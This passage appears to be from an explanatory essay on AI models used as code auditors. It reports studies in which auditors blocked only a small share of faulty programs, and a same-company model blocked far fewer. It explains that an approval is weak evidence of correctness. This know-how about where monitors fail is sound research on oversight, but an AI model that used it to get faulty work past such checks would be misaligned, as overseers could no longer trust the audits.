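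Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the reviewer's corrected version on tests. For the refund job, a reviewer that objects to the month comparison would have to supply a corrected function. If the two functions give different results for Cy, the owner can choose which result she wants. If nobody can find an input on which they differ, the objection probably isn't worth her time.

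In Dong's main experiment, the auditors missed most of the faulty programs. The experiment included 150 correct programs and 110 faulty ones that had passed the tests shown to the auditor but failed hidden tests. CrossAudit's standard auditor came from a different company than the model that wrote the programs. A single reading blocked 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight separate readings together blocked 30.0%, but they also blocked 16.0% of the correct programs.

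At those rates, the auditor's approval is weak evidence that a program is correct. If 10 of 100 programs were faulty, eight readings would block 3 of them, along with about 14 of the 90 correct programs. About 83 programs would get through, 7 of them faulty, so approval would lower the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 8.5%.

Jin and Chen's models seem far too strict and Dong's auditors far too lenient, but the two studies gave them different tasks. Every faulty program in Dong's experiment had already passed the visible tests, so the faults that were easier to catch were gone. The auditor also had to judge whether a fault was serious enough to block the program.

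That threshold had a large effect. A stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the programs blocked only about 4% of the faulty programs over eight readings. When Dong counted every objection, including minor ones, the stronger model flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones. A reviewer may therefore learn more from an AI auditor's full list of objections than from its verdict, though with more false alarms.

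Many of the missed faults may not have been visible from the task description. Auditors from the first three groups of models Dong tried never blocked 57 of the faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that the description didn't settle the right result for 44 of these. Dong added this analysis after seeing the results, and one rater was the agent that had run the experiments, so the exact share is uncertain.

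An auditor that has only the owner's sentence is in the same position with Ben, so requiring a pass or fail verdict encourages it to guess. It could instead write under open questions: "The request does not say whether two equal charges to one customer are always a double charge."
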